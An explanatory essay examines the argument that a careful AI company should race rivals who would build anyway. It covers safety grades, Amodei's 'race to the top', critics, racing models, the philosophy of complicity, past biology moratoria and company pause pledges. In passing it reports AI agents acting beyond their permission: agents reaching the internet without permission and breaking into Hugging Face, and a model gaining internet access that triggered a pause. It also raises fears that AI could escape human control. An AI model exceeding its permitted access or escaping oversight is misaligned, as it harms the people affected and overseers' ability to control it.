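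The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies from A to F, using 37 indicators in six areas. Anthropic received the highest overall grade and led in every area except risk assessment, where OpenAI led. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Grades were lowest for existential safety, meaning plans to prevent an extreme disaster, where no company scored above a C− and most got a D or lower. The reviewers also criticised four companies for weakening their pledges to pause.

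The grades are averages of expert opinions. Each reviewer chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed. The institute also campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and some reviewers are prominent critics of the industry, although that doesn't make their complaints wrong.

More fundamentally, graders are limited to what companies publish or choose to tell them. OpenAI received the best grade for risk assessment in the Summer 2026 edition, which used evidence up to 3 June. About a week before that cutoff, a team inside the company had seen its agents reaching the internet without permission.

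## Is it a good reason to build that a rival would build it anyway?

Careful development takes time and money, so a careful company may lose to a less careful one. Many developers justify building a dangerous technology by arguing that, if a less careful rival would otherwise build it first, the world is safer with a careful company in the lead. This argument helped persuade physicists to join the Manhattan Project. It is now central to the moral defence of Anthropic, whose leaders warn that AI could do catastrophic harm.

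### A careful company at the frontier

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives the strongest form of the argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that the chance of an AI disaster depends on how carefully developers train their models, what safeguards they add, and whether they hold back a model that looks dangerous, and he rejects comparing AI to a roll of the dice with fixed odds. Many organisations can build powerful AI, so how they build it matters a great deal. A careful company can reduce the risk from its own models and, Amodei argues, from everyone else's too.

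Amodei calls this wider effect the "race to the top". Other companies can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and they have to match its good practices to hire the same people. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in that practice. He denies that the aim is to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI.

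The strategy works best for the leading company, because it has more influence over the others. Amodei admits that this creates a tension, since being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build it first and its benefits are so large. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

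### Nine costly choices

Any company can say that it is the careful one, so Amodei points to choices that cost Anthropic money. A company that was only pretending to care would have less reason to make them. In October 2026 he replied to criticism from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI with nine examples, which Mowshowitz lists in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026):

1. supporting SB 53, California's AI safety law
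2. very strict safeguards against biological misuse
3. delaying the general release of its Mythos models
4. publishing *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay on AI policy
5. a clash with the US Department of War
6. supporting export controls
7. refusing to sell to companies based in China
8. publishing extensive reports on its models
9. contributing 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund

The Mythos delay is the easiest case to weigh. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic had the models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, it gave access only to a few cyber defence partners. Amodei thinks Anthropic probably lost much of a several-month lead by waiting.

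Calvin also had a list of nine. It included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, the removal of Anthropic's promises to pause unilaterally, and a draft federal bill that would have overridden parts of state law. Amodei answered that the investments were ordinary business and predated his call for a slower pace. He defended the changes to the safety rules as necessary flexibility, and accepted that Anthropic could have handled some of the other matters better.

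Amodei's list is decent evidence of good faith, though some of the choices also benefit Anthropic commercially. Export controls, for example, hold back its Chinese competitors. Mowshowitz accepts that the choices were costly but thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them. A company can also act entirely in good faith and still make the world more dangerous.

### Soares, Zarkesh and the November statement

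Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team, and left in 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), he argues that people who believe their company is the safest have a strong altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. He does not question Anthropic's sincerity. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to research more capable AI at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to think it desirable to push towards AI that improves itself.

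Zarkesh credits Anthropic with real sacrifices, such as delaying its next large training run and moving many researchers to safety work. But he believes the company has significantly accelerated the race by advancing the frontier, putting pressure on OpenAI and Google, and giving Chinese companies better models to learn from.

Zarkesh also thinks the race argument gives Anthropic a reason to distrust its rivals. If its staff came to think better of OpenAI, they would find it harder to justify their own speed, and they would have to consider whether work they were proud of had done harm. He says he did not see how much this had affected his own reasoning until he left.

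Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute does not claim to know whether being safer than the competition makes it moral to build something that threatens everyone's life. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he argues that anyone who does so takes on a greater duty "to do everything in your power to *change the circumstances*". He thinks Anthropic has fallen short of this duty, partly because its leaders do not speak plainly. He says that Amodei changed the subject when the journalist Anderson Cooper asked him whether he believed AI could kill all humans.

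On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. They also accuse it of using "safety branding" to win over investors, staff and the public while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Soares signed the statement, as did Huw Price, who founded the Cambridge centre on existential risk with Martin Rees. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that people who want companies to build AI as fast as possible also signed it.

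The signatories were so varied that they probably had different reasons for signing, so the breadth of the coalition is weaker evidence than it looks. The statement also doesn't compare Anthropic's systems with its rivals' systems, which could be more dangerous even if Anthropic's are unsafe.

Anthropic declined to comment on Zarkesh's letter, according to a Business Insider report cited in Faisal's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (2026). NPR reported in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) that Amodei said at the stock market listing, the day after the November statement, that an obsession with safety had been part of Anthropic from the start. His claim is about motives, so it doesn't settle whether Anthropic has made the race faster.

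### From 20% to 15%

Suppose a rival is building an AI system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and you could build one with a 10% chance. If you stay out, the risk is 20%. If you join and each of you is equally likely to finish first, it is

(0.5 × 10%) + (0.5 × 20%) = 15%.

Joining therefore removes a quarter of the risk. But you and your rival may now hurry because you are both afraid of losing. If racing raises both risks by more than a third, the total goes from 15% to above 20%, and the world would have been safer without you, even though your system is still half as dangerous as your rival's.

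The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Risk if you stay out | Risk if you join |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 15% |
| Racing raises both risks by half | 20% | 22.5% |
| The rival has only a 50% chance of building | 10% | 12.5% |
| Your system is really as dangerous as the rival's | 20% | 20% |
| Your example cuts the rival's risk to 12% | 20% | 11% |
| Both systems come into use, with independent risks | 20% | 28% |

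The last row matters because AI companies keep building after a rival finishes first. The original calculation works only if the winner's system prevents the loser's from doing harm. Amodei thinks careful developers' systems will be among the best defences against those of careless developers, but that defence would have to work very well to bring the risk from 28% to below 20%.

The race to the top strengthens the argument most. If your example cut the rival's risk to 12%, joining would still be worthwhile unless racing raised both risks by more than about 80%. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether careful companies make their rivals safer.

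### What the evidence supports

Anthropic has good reason to assume that somebody else will build frontier AI, since OpenAI, Google and several Chinese companies would carry on if it closed. But each of those companies can say the same about the others. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that staff at four leading companies acknowledge that none can slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". If each company would stop provided that the others did, the companies themselves create much of the inevitability, and an agreement could remove that part of it.

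A company that relies on the race argument should therefore be willing to stop if its rivals stop, which is close to the exit strategy that William Saunders wants from anyone who races. In the example with the uncertain rival, building your system only if the rival went ahead would cut the risk of joining from 12.5% to 7.5%, which would make joining safer than staying out.

There is some evidence that Anthropic is more careful than its competitors. It scored highest in both recent gradings of AI companies, although no company did well on preventing an extreme disaster. Even a long critique on the forum LessWrong, *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), grants that its models are currently better behaved than OpenAI's. But this is far from showing that Anthropic would build superintelligence at half the risk. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance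 that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he says the company is trying its best but does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Nobody has solved that problem, and being better at ordinary safety may help little with it.

Companies are also poor judges of whether they are safer than their rivals. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they did not trust Google to control advanced AI, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over similar worries. Each new company added a competitor, believing it would be more careful than the last.

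The weakest of the three assumptions is that joining won't speed up the field. Amodei concedes that a leading company does speed it up, though nobody has measured by how much. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would leave less time to solve alignment, draw money and people away from safety research, and encourage secrecy, which would make it harder for the public to debate the risks.

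A laboratory experiment gives some idea of how competition might affect caution. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people race in pairs. In each round, a player could develop safely and move one step, or develop unsafely and move a step and a half for a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe moves increased the player's own chance of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers expected people to play more safely with a 90% maximum than with a 60% maximum, but found no significant difference. People's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

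Players' choices varied with their opponent's behaviour. When two players were level and one had just played safe, that player's odds of switching to an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one. Players also tended to take more risks when they were behind and fewer when they were ahead. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and the players risked only their own winnings, so the evidence is suggestive at best. If companies behave similarly, a careful leader has room to slow down, but its lead will push the companies behind it to take more risks.

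Being ahead of rivals helps only if the developer uses its lead. CA23 suggests that Anthropic plans to race to the most capable AI it can control, then pause and spend its lead on alignment research, but CA23 estimates that this lead would be less than a month. Even if research halved the remaining risk every year, a month of research would remove only about 6% of that risk.

### Does a careful company raise its rivals' standards?

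In September 2026, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI began a trial of something similar in November. This looks like a race to the top, though OpenAI had other reasons to act, since by then its agents had broken into Hugging Face and the White House had called for similar steps across the industry. *Two Anthropics* likewise points out that rivals adopted safety frameworks resembling Anthropic's, but also faced the same pressure from regulators.

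In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence so that it can lead a race on safety, and that other companies respond by speeding up their work on both. The safety gains don't justify the faster development if, as he believes, even the best current safety practices are badly inadequate.

He also notes Amodei's concession that a company can still raise others' standards when it is not in the lead, though less strongly. This weakens the case for being first. A company in second place would lose some influence on standards but also put less pressure on everyone else. Amodei's recruiting example depends on being a place where good researchers want to work, which may not require having the most capable model.

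### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, show how a race could be dangerous even if no team is more reckless than any other. In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

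A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team does not care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose that nobody knows how skilled anyone is, and that every team starts with the same level of safety. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Each extra win is worth *se*, because the team succeeds in place of a rival. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Cutting corners stops being worthwhile when the gain equals the cost:

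*se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *µ*/(*en*).

(If this is more than 1, teams take every precaution.) Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them increases. It rises with *µ*, because skimping on safety helps less when skill matters more. The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for *µ* = 1, including those for teams that know their own skill or everyone's.

| Enmity | Teams | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's skill | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
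|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams usually make a disaster more likely, which weakens the case for founding a company to make the race safer. A single team would take every precaution because it has no rivals. But more teams can make a disaster less likely when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. For example, when *µ*, the importance of skill relative to risk-taking, is 5 and the enmity between teams is 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

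Better information about the teams' skill is also dangerous. If teams know where they stand, the leader needs only enough speed to stay ahead of the runner-up, so its safety is its lead divided by the enmity between teams, *e*. With enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.1, the leader takes a tenth of the possible precautions and has a 90% chance of causing a disaster. Teams that don't know who is ahead have less reason to respond to a close rival.

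This does not mean that companies should keep everything secret, since Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can undermine trust and make agreements harder to reach. They recommend reducing enmity through joint projects and shared aims, and merging teams where possible. Zarkesh's worry about distrust also applies, because a company that thinks the worst of its rivals will accept more risk to beat them.

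The model leaves out a lot. Each team chooses its level of safety only once, there is no regulator, and customers never punish a careless company. Every team also has the same attitude to safety, so the model cannot be used to test Amodei's claim that one team might set an example. It still undermines the idea that a race is dangerous only because the wrong people might win.

### Glover and Williams

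Even if joining the race reduces the overall risk, a company that builds a system with a 10% risk of catastrophe still creates that danger. Philosophers argued about this kind of case long before modern AI.

Jonathan Glover's "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975) begins with a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this work but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he refuses. Glover points out that a hired assassin could say the same. If this excuses the scientist, it seems to excuse almost any wrong that someone else would otherwise commit.

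Glover, who took consequences seriously, replied that the claim to make no difference is often false. Refusing a job may encourage others to refuse, while taking it may make it seem more acceptable. He also argued that people should not treat small harms as zero. In his best-known example, 100 armed bandits come to a village where 100 people are about to eat lunch, each from a bowl of 100 beans. If each bandit steals one bowl, each has clearly harmed someone. If each instead takes one bean from every bowl, no bandit makes a noticeable difference to anyone, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a share of the harm, even if nobody could notice that share alone. By the same reasoning, a company cannot dismiss the pressure it adds to a race merely because nine others add as much.

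On the race argument, taking part makes things better, which is a stronger claim than the scientist's excuse. Bernard Williams had considered this stronger claim two years earlier in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. In his example, George, a chemist with a family to support, cannot find work. He opposes chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job in a laboratory that researches them. If he declines, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research much more zealously.

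A utilitarian, who judges actions by their results, would tell George to take the job. Williams doubted that this was right. He objected that utilitarians make George as responsible for what the other chemist would do as for what George does himself. He also objected that they ask George to treat his deepest convictions as one more item in a calculation. Williams thought this attacked George's integrity, by which he meant the connection between a person's actions and the commitments that make up their life.

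George has a better case than an AI company does. He would fill an existing vacancy, so the number of weapons chemists would stay the same, and he could work slowly. Someone who takes a safety job at an existing AI company might be in a similar position. The founders of a new company add a competitor, and if their strategy requires them to stay at the frontier, they cannot work slowly.

Williams's argument also helps explain why someone might reasonably leave even if the work goes on without them, as Joseph Rotblat did. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, and that he did not want to contribute to the race between them. But integrity is an unreliable guide to whether a company does more good than harm. Zarkesh observed that people who see themselves as altruists find it especially painful to admit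 that their work may be harmful.

### Proposals to slow down together

If racing is dangerous and no company will stop alone, the obvious alternative is for the companies to slow down together. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies supported preparing for this in "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). They said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop these tools. They did not ask any company to slow down yet.

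People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this description in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), arguing that racing increases the danger to the racer as well, that its benefits may be smaller than people think, and that it makes opponents more likely to race. If they are right, a country that knew its rival was holding back would have good reason to hold back too. Each side would then most need a way to check on the other, which is the kind of tool "Pacing the Frontier" asks for.

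Company leaders went further in September. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities, though not a halt. Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of the time. The growing use of AI to build better AI and the attack on Hugging Face had changed his mind. He now believed even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

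Amodei proposed that evaluators work inside each company. Companies in democracies would agree, with government help, on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. In November he suggested a law that would include a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably to the September essay. Karpf agrees that competition between AI companies is dangerous but does not want the industry to police itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when its chief executive called for a slower race. A rule that slows every company equally could help the leader stay ahead, which is a good reason for someone other than the leader to write it.

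The companies would also have to agree on what to measure. On 22 November OpenAI published figures for how well its models predict text during training, which AI companies normally guard closely, and proposed shared safety metrics. Zarkesh calls this a "true olive branch", but adds that such figures are only a rough guide to how much harm a model could do, and that OpenAI may favour a measure that suits it. In the racing model, disclosing capabilities may intensify the race if no agreement follows, but companies can hardly reach an agreement without it.

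The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, objects that the United States cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause". His objection has some merit. In October Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws, so the United States may not have much of a lead to give up by pausing.

According to Mowshowitz, Amodei's answer is that the United States has other ways to hold China back, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. The evidence from GLM-5.3 casts some doubt on whether the advantage is that large. But if Chinese developers keep up partly by training on the outputs of American models, as Zarkesh suggests, slower progress at the American frontier would slow them down too, though nobody knows by how much.

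Bessent's objection is strongest against a long halt by the United States alone. It is much weaker against trying to negotiate a slowdown that both countries could verify, because nobody can know whether China would refuse until someone makes it a serious offer. The two governments have already agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Bessent also said that if China pulled ahead, "nothing else matters", but an American system that escaped human control would be a disaster for both countries, whichever was ahead.

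## Has voluntary restraint worked?

AI companies have not yet slowed down together, but biologists have several times agreed to stop experiments they thought might be dangerous. Such a halt, usually temporary, is called a moratorium. It works only if everyone able to do the experiments either chooses not to or can be stopped by someone else.

### Gene splicing, 1974 to 1975

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His graduate student Janet Mertz wanted to know whether the virus's DNA would copy itself inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. After she described the plan at a workshop, Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Berg could not be certain that his staff were safe, so he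 postponed the work.

By 1973 other scientists had found a much easier way to splice genes. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including the inventors of the new method, published the letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked scientists everywhere to join them in deferring two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other put DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, into a form that bacteria could copy. They did not ask anyone to defer other experiments, and they admitted that they were relying on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk".

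Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, says that everyone observed the moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments. Many scientists objected to it, and any trained molecular biologist with the right enzymes could have broken it. But Berg's account can cover only open research. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) describes a secret Soviet effort, begun in the early 1970s, to use the new genetics for weapons, including bacteria that resist antibiotics. Soviet scientists may not have had the skill to break the moratorium while it lasted, but if they had broken it, nobody outside would have known.

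The moratorium held for seven months. It ended in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference, where most participants agreed to resume the work under strict safeguards. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these into detailed guidelines in 1976. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the guidelines matched the precautions to the experiment. Laboratories under the strictest rules needed airlocks and showers, and some experiments required weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH paid for most of the research, so it could withhold money from anyone who ignored the rules.

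Fredrickson, who ran the NIH at the time, remembers the following five years as an angry struggle, with town meetings, lawsuits and bills in Congress. None of the bills became law. By 2004 scientists had done hundreds of millions of such experiments, and Berg knew of no documented harm to public health. Rees therefore calls the moratorium "perhaps over-cautious" in retrospect but still an encouraging precedent. Given what the scientists knew in 1974, a delay of only seven months was a sensible precaution. The moratorium shows that scientists can stop, but because the danger turned out to be so small, it is not evidence that stopping prevented a disaster.

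### Bird flu, from 2011

In 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier announced at a conference that his team had made an airborne strain of H5N1 bird flu. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes him calling it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between people. Fouchier's team and another, led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for flu in humans.

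Both teams wanted to publish. An American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that could help someone misuse the work, but it could not compel them to. In March 2012, after seeing revised papers, the board voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's. Both papers appeared within three months, after which nobody could withdraw the methods, even though scientists could still extend a pause in experiments.

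In January 2012, the leaders of the two teams and 37 colleagues agreed to pause some of their research for 60 days. The pause covered work likely to make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals, as well as experiments with live strains that already did. Few other flu laboratories had the skill to break the pause, and most of the leading researchers had signed. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes how the signatories extended the pause until it had lasted a year.

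The researchers who had declared the pause also ended it. In *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended*, published in October 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and Adolfo García-Sastre pointed out that experts in several countries had already reviewed the safety of the work. A Dutch commission thought an enhanced version of the second-highest containment level was enough, but Canada required the highest. In January 2013, 40 scientists declared the pause over because its aims "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others". The United States was still writing its rules. According to CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013), Fouchier planned to restart his work within weeks, except for the part funded by the NIH, while Kawaoka had to wait.

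Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called this "premature and irresponsible", since no independent assessment had found that the benefits outweighed the risks. An editorial in *Nature* also regretted the lack of such an assessment. A serious weakness of a voluntary pause is that the people who most want to resume work decide when it ends.

The next halt came from the government. In 2014 American government laboratories sent out live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox and contaminated a mild flu virus with H5N1. That October the White House stopped new funding for research that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious in mammals. The halt initially affected up to 18 NIH projects. The U.S. government (2014) said it had stopped work done under contract but had only asked scientists with existing grants to pause. Agency heads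 could exempt anything "urgently necessary" for public health or national security. Scientists with private or foreign money could carry on.

The government planned to take 12 months but took 38, ending the funding pause in December 2017, when the health department adopted a new system for reviewing such projects. Epstein thinks the system's most important rule, which dates from 2013, is that the government should pay to create a dangerous virus only if a similar one could arise in nature. Otherwise, researchers would be preparing for a pandemic that only their own work was likely to cause. The 2024 version of the policy omitted this rule.

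In May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding for dangerous research of this kind and promised a new policy within months. In September, Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines had passed without one. The policy came out in July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous in any of seven ways if the consequences for society could be serious. An independent body reviews borderline proposals. Scientists who find that their work may fall under the ban must stop at once and report it within 24 hours, and those who fail to do so can lose federal funding for up to five years.

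The American Society for Microbiology objects that the banned categories are so broad that the policy will make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The policy still does not bind institutions without federal money. It only "strongly" encourages them to adopt similar oversight, and the government concedes that it would need further legal powers to stop all such research.

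### The edited babies of 2018

Human embryo editing is a useful test of voluntary restraint because so many scientists agreed on the limit before someone crossed it. Editing an embryo could harm the child and any descendants, who would inherit the changes, but it does not threaten people everywhere.

Several leading biologists, including Berg, called for restraint in early 2015, when a new tool called CRISPR had made gene editing cheap and fairly easy. That December the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed to it. They did not object to laboratory research on embryos. Any well-equipped fertility laboratory could have ignored the declaration.

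In November 2018, less than three years after the 2015 summit on human gene editing, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child followed in 2019. Beforehand, he had confided in several American scientists. Some told him they disapproved, but none warned the public. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter with Berg and chaired the summit, called the affair "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community". A Chinese court later sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

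Other laboratories did not rush to copy him, and a third summit in 2023 concluded that such births were still unacceptable. The norm therefore survived, although the halt failed. Surviving a violation would matter less for a norm against releasing a pandemic virus, since a single release could cause a catastrophe. Commercial interest in embryo editing is also growing. In 2025 the San Francisco company Preventive announced that it had raised nearly $30 million to study whether the technique could be made safe.

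### Mirror-image bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned that nobody should build mirror-image bacteria unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe. Some had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. The scientists wanted to stop work on whole organisms that can reproduce, but not on the mirror-image molecules that chemists already make.

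Nobody can break this halt yet. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years. BBC Science Focus reported in July 2026 that no group was known to be trying, although the European Union, the United States and China had all funded projects, some as recently as 2019.

The halt has therefore lasted two years without a real test, but its supporters have used the time to cut off funding in advance. According to ECOticias, Renaissance Philanthropy and the Sloan Foundation, both American philanthropies, have ruled out paying for any attempt to make mirror organisms. The American policy of July 2026 also bans federal funding for creating them. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium.

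The scientists have yet to agree on where to stop, and WHO (2026) notes that some want to draw the line at mirror ribosomes. A ribosome is the part of a cell that builds proteins, and a mirror version would be a large step towards a mirror cell. Not everyone is convinced of the danger. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reports one immunologist's complaint that the warning included too little about how the immune system might respond, or about the many drugs that might work against mirror bacteria. These are good reasons to research the danger further, which scientists can do without building the organism.

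### What AI companies promised

AI companies made separate promises to pause, each covering its own models. In September 2023 Anthropic said it would pause training if its models became more powerful than its safety measures could handle. That December OpenAI said it would release only models it rated a medium risk or lower after adding safeguards, and would stop developing any it still rated critical. In May 2024 Google DeepMind said it planned to pause release or development, or take other protective steps, if a model was nearing a dangerous level of ability before safeguards were ready. In February 2025 Meta promised to stop developing a model if it posed a critical risk that the company could not reduce.

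Only the companies could enforce these promises, and they soon changed them. In February 2025 Google DeepMind added that it might follow its own rules only if other developers adopted similar ones. Two months later OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it said it would announce the change and still be more careful than the rival. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if others did not. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta has also weakened or abandoned such pledges.

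The companies' main reason was competition. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do useful safety research. This is the race argument again, used to justify changing a promise Anthropic made when it already had rivals.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index said the changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Some of the reviewers are critics of the industry, but anyone can confirm that the promises are weaker by comparing the old and new documents.

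A conditional promise can be at least as good as an unconditional one, since a company may break a promise it considers ruinous. "We will stop if you stop" could even be the start of an agreement. But the companies have not made their conditions clear. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all said they would support a joint pause, though, according to the institute, only if several companies in several countries stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. None has offered to stop first or specified what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide.

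### When AI companies did stop

Companies have stopped some work without waiting for their rivals. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. On 20 September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one gained limited internet access, and it resumed on 1 October with tighter containment. In both cases OpenAI proposed the pause, decided what it covered and could have ended it at any time.

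OpenAI's eleven-day pause is strong evidence against the claim that competition makes any unilateral pause impossible, but much weaker evidence that a company would stop for a year. OpenAI was responding to specific failures that it knew how to address, so it could expect to resume soon. A company that stopped because nobody knew how to control a system would not know when it could resume, and it would fall further behind with every month that its rivals kept working.

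Anthropic delayed the general release of its Mythos models for longer, about four months, because they could find and exploit unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser, in some cases for less than $50 a run. But Anthropic's partners could still use the models, and the company did not have to stop developing new ones.

Anthropic decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough, and in June it publicly released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend the model on national security grounds. The government may have been too cautious, but its order shows how far a developer and an outside authority can disagree about when a halt should end.

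### The unilateralist's curse

A halt can fail even if every developer is careful and means well, because one of them can make an honest mistake. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg imagine scientists who have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV. Most think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and it soon becomes widely known.

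Suppose that ten teams could each carry out a project that is in fact too dangerous, and that each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%.

| Number of teams | Chance that at least one proceeds if each has a 10% chance of error | If each has a 1% chance of error |
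|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 19% | 2% |
| 5 | 41% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 39% |

Ten teams would each have to be about ten times more reliable than a single team to keep the overall risk the same. They would need less extra reliability if they tended to make the same mistakes, because they would then be more likely to be right or wrong together.

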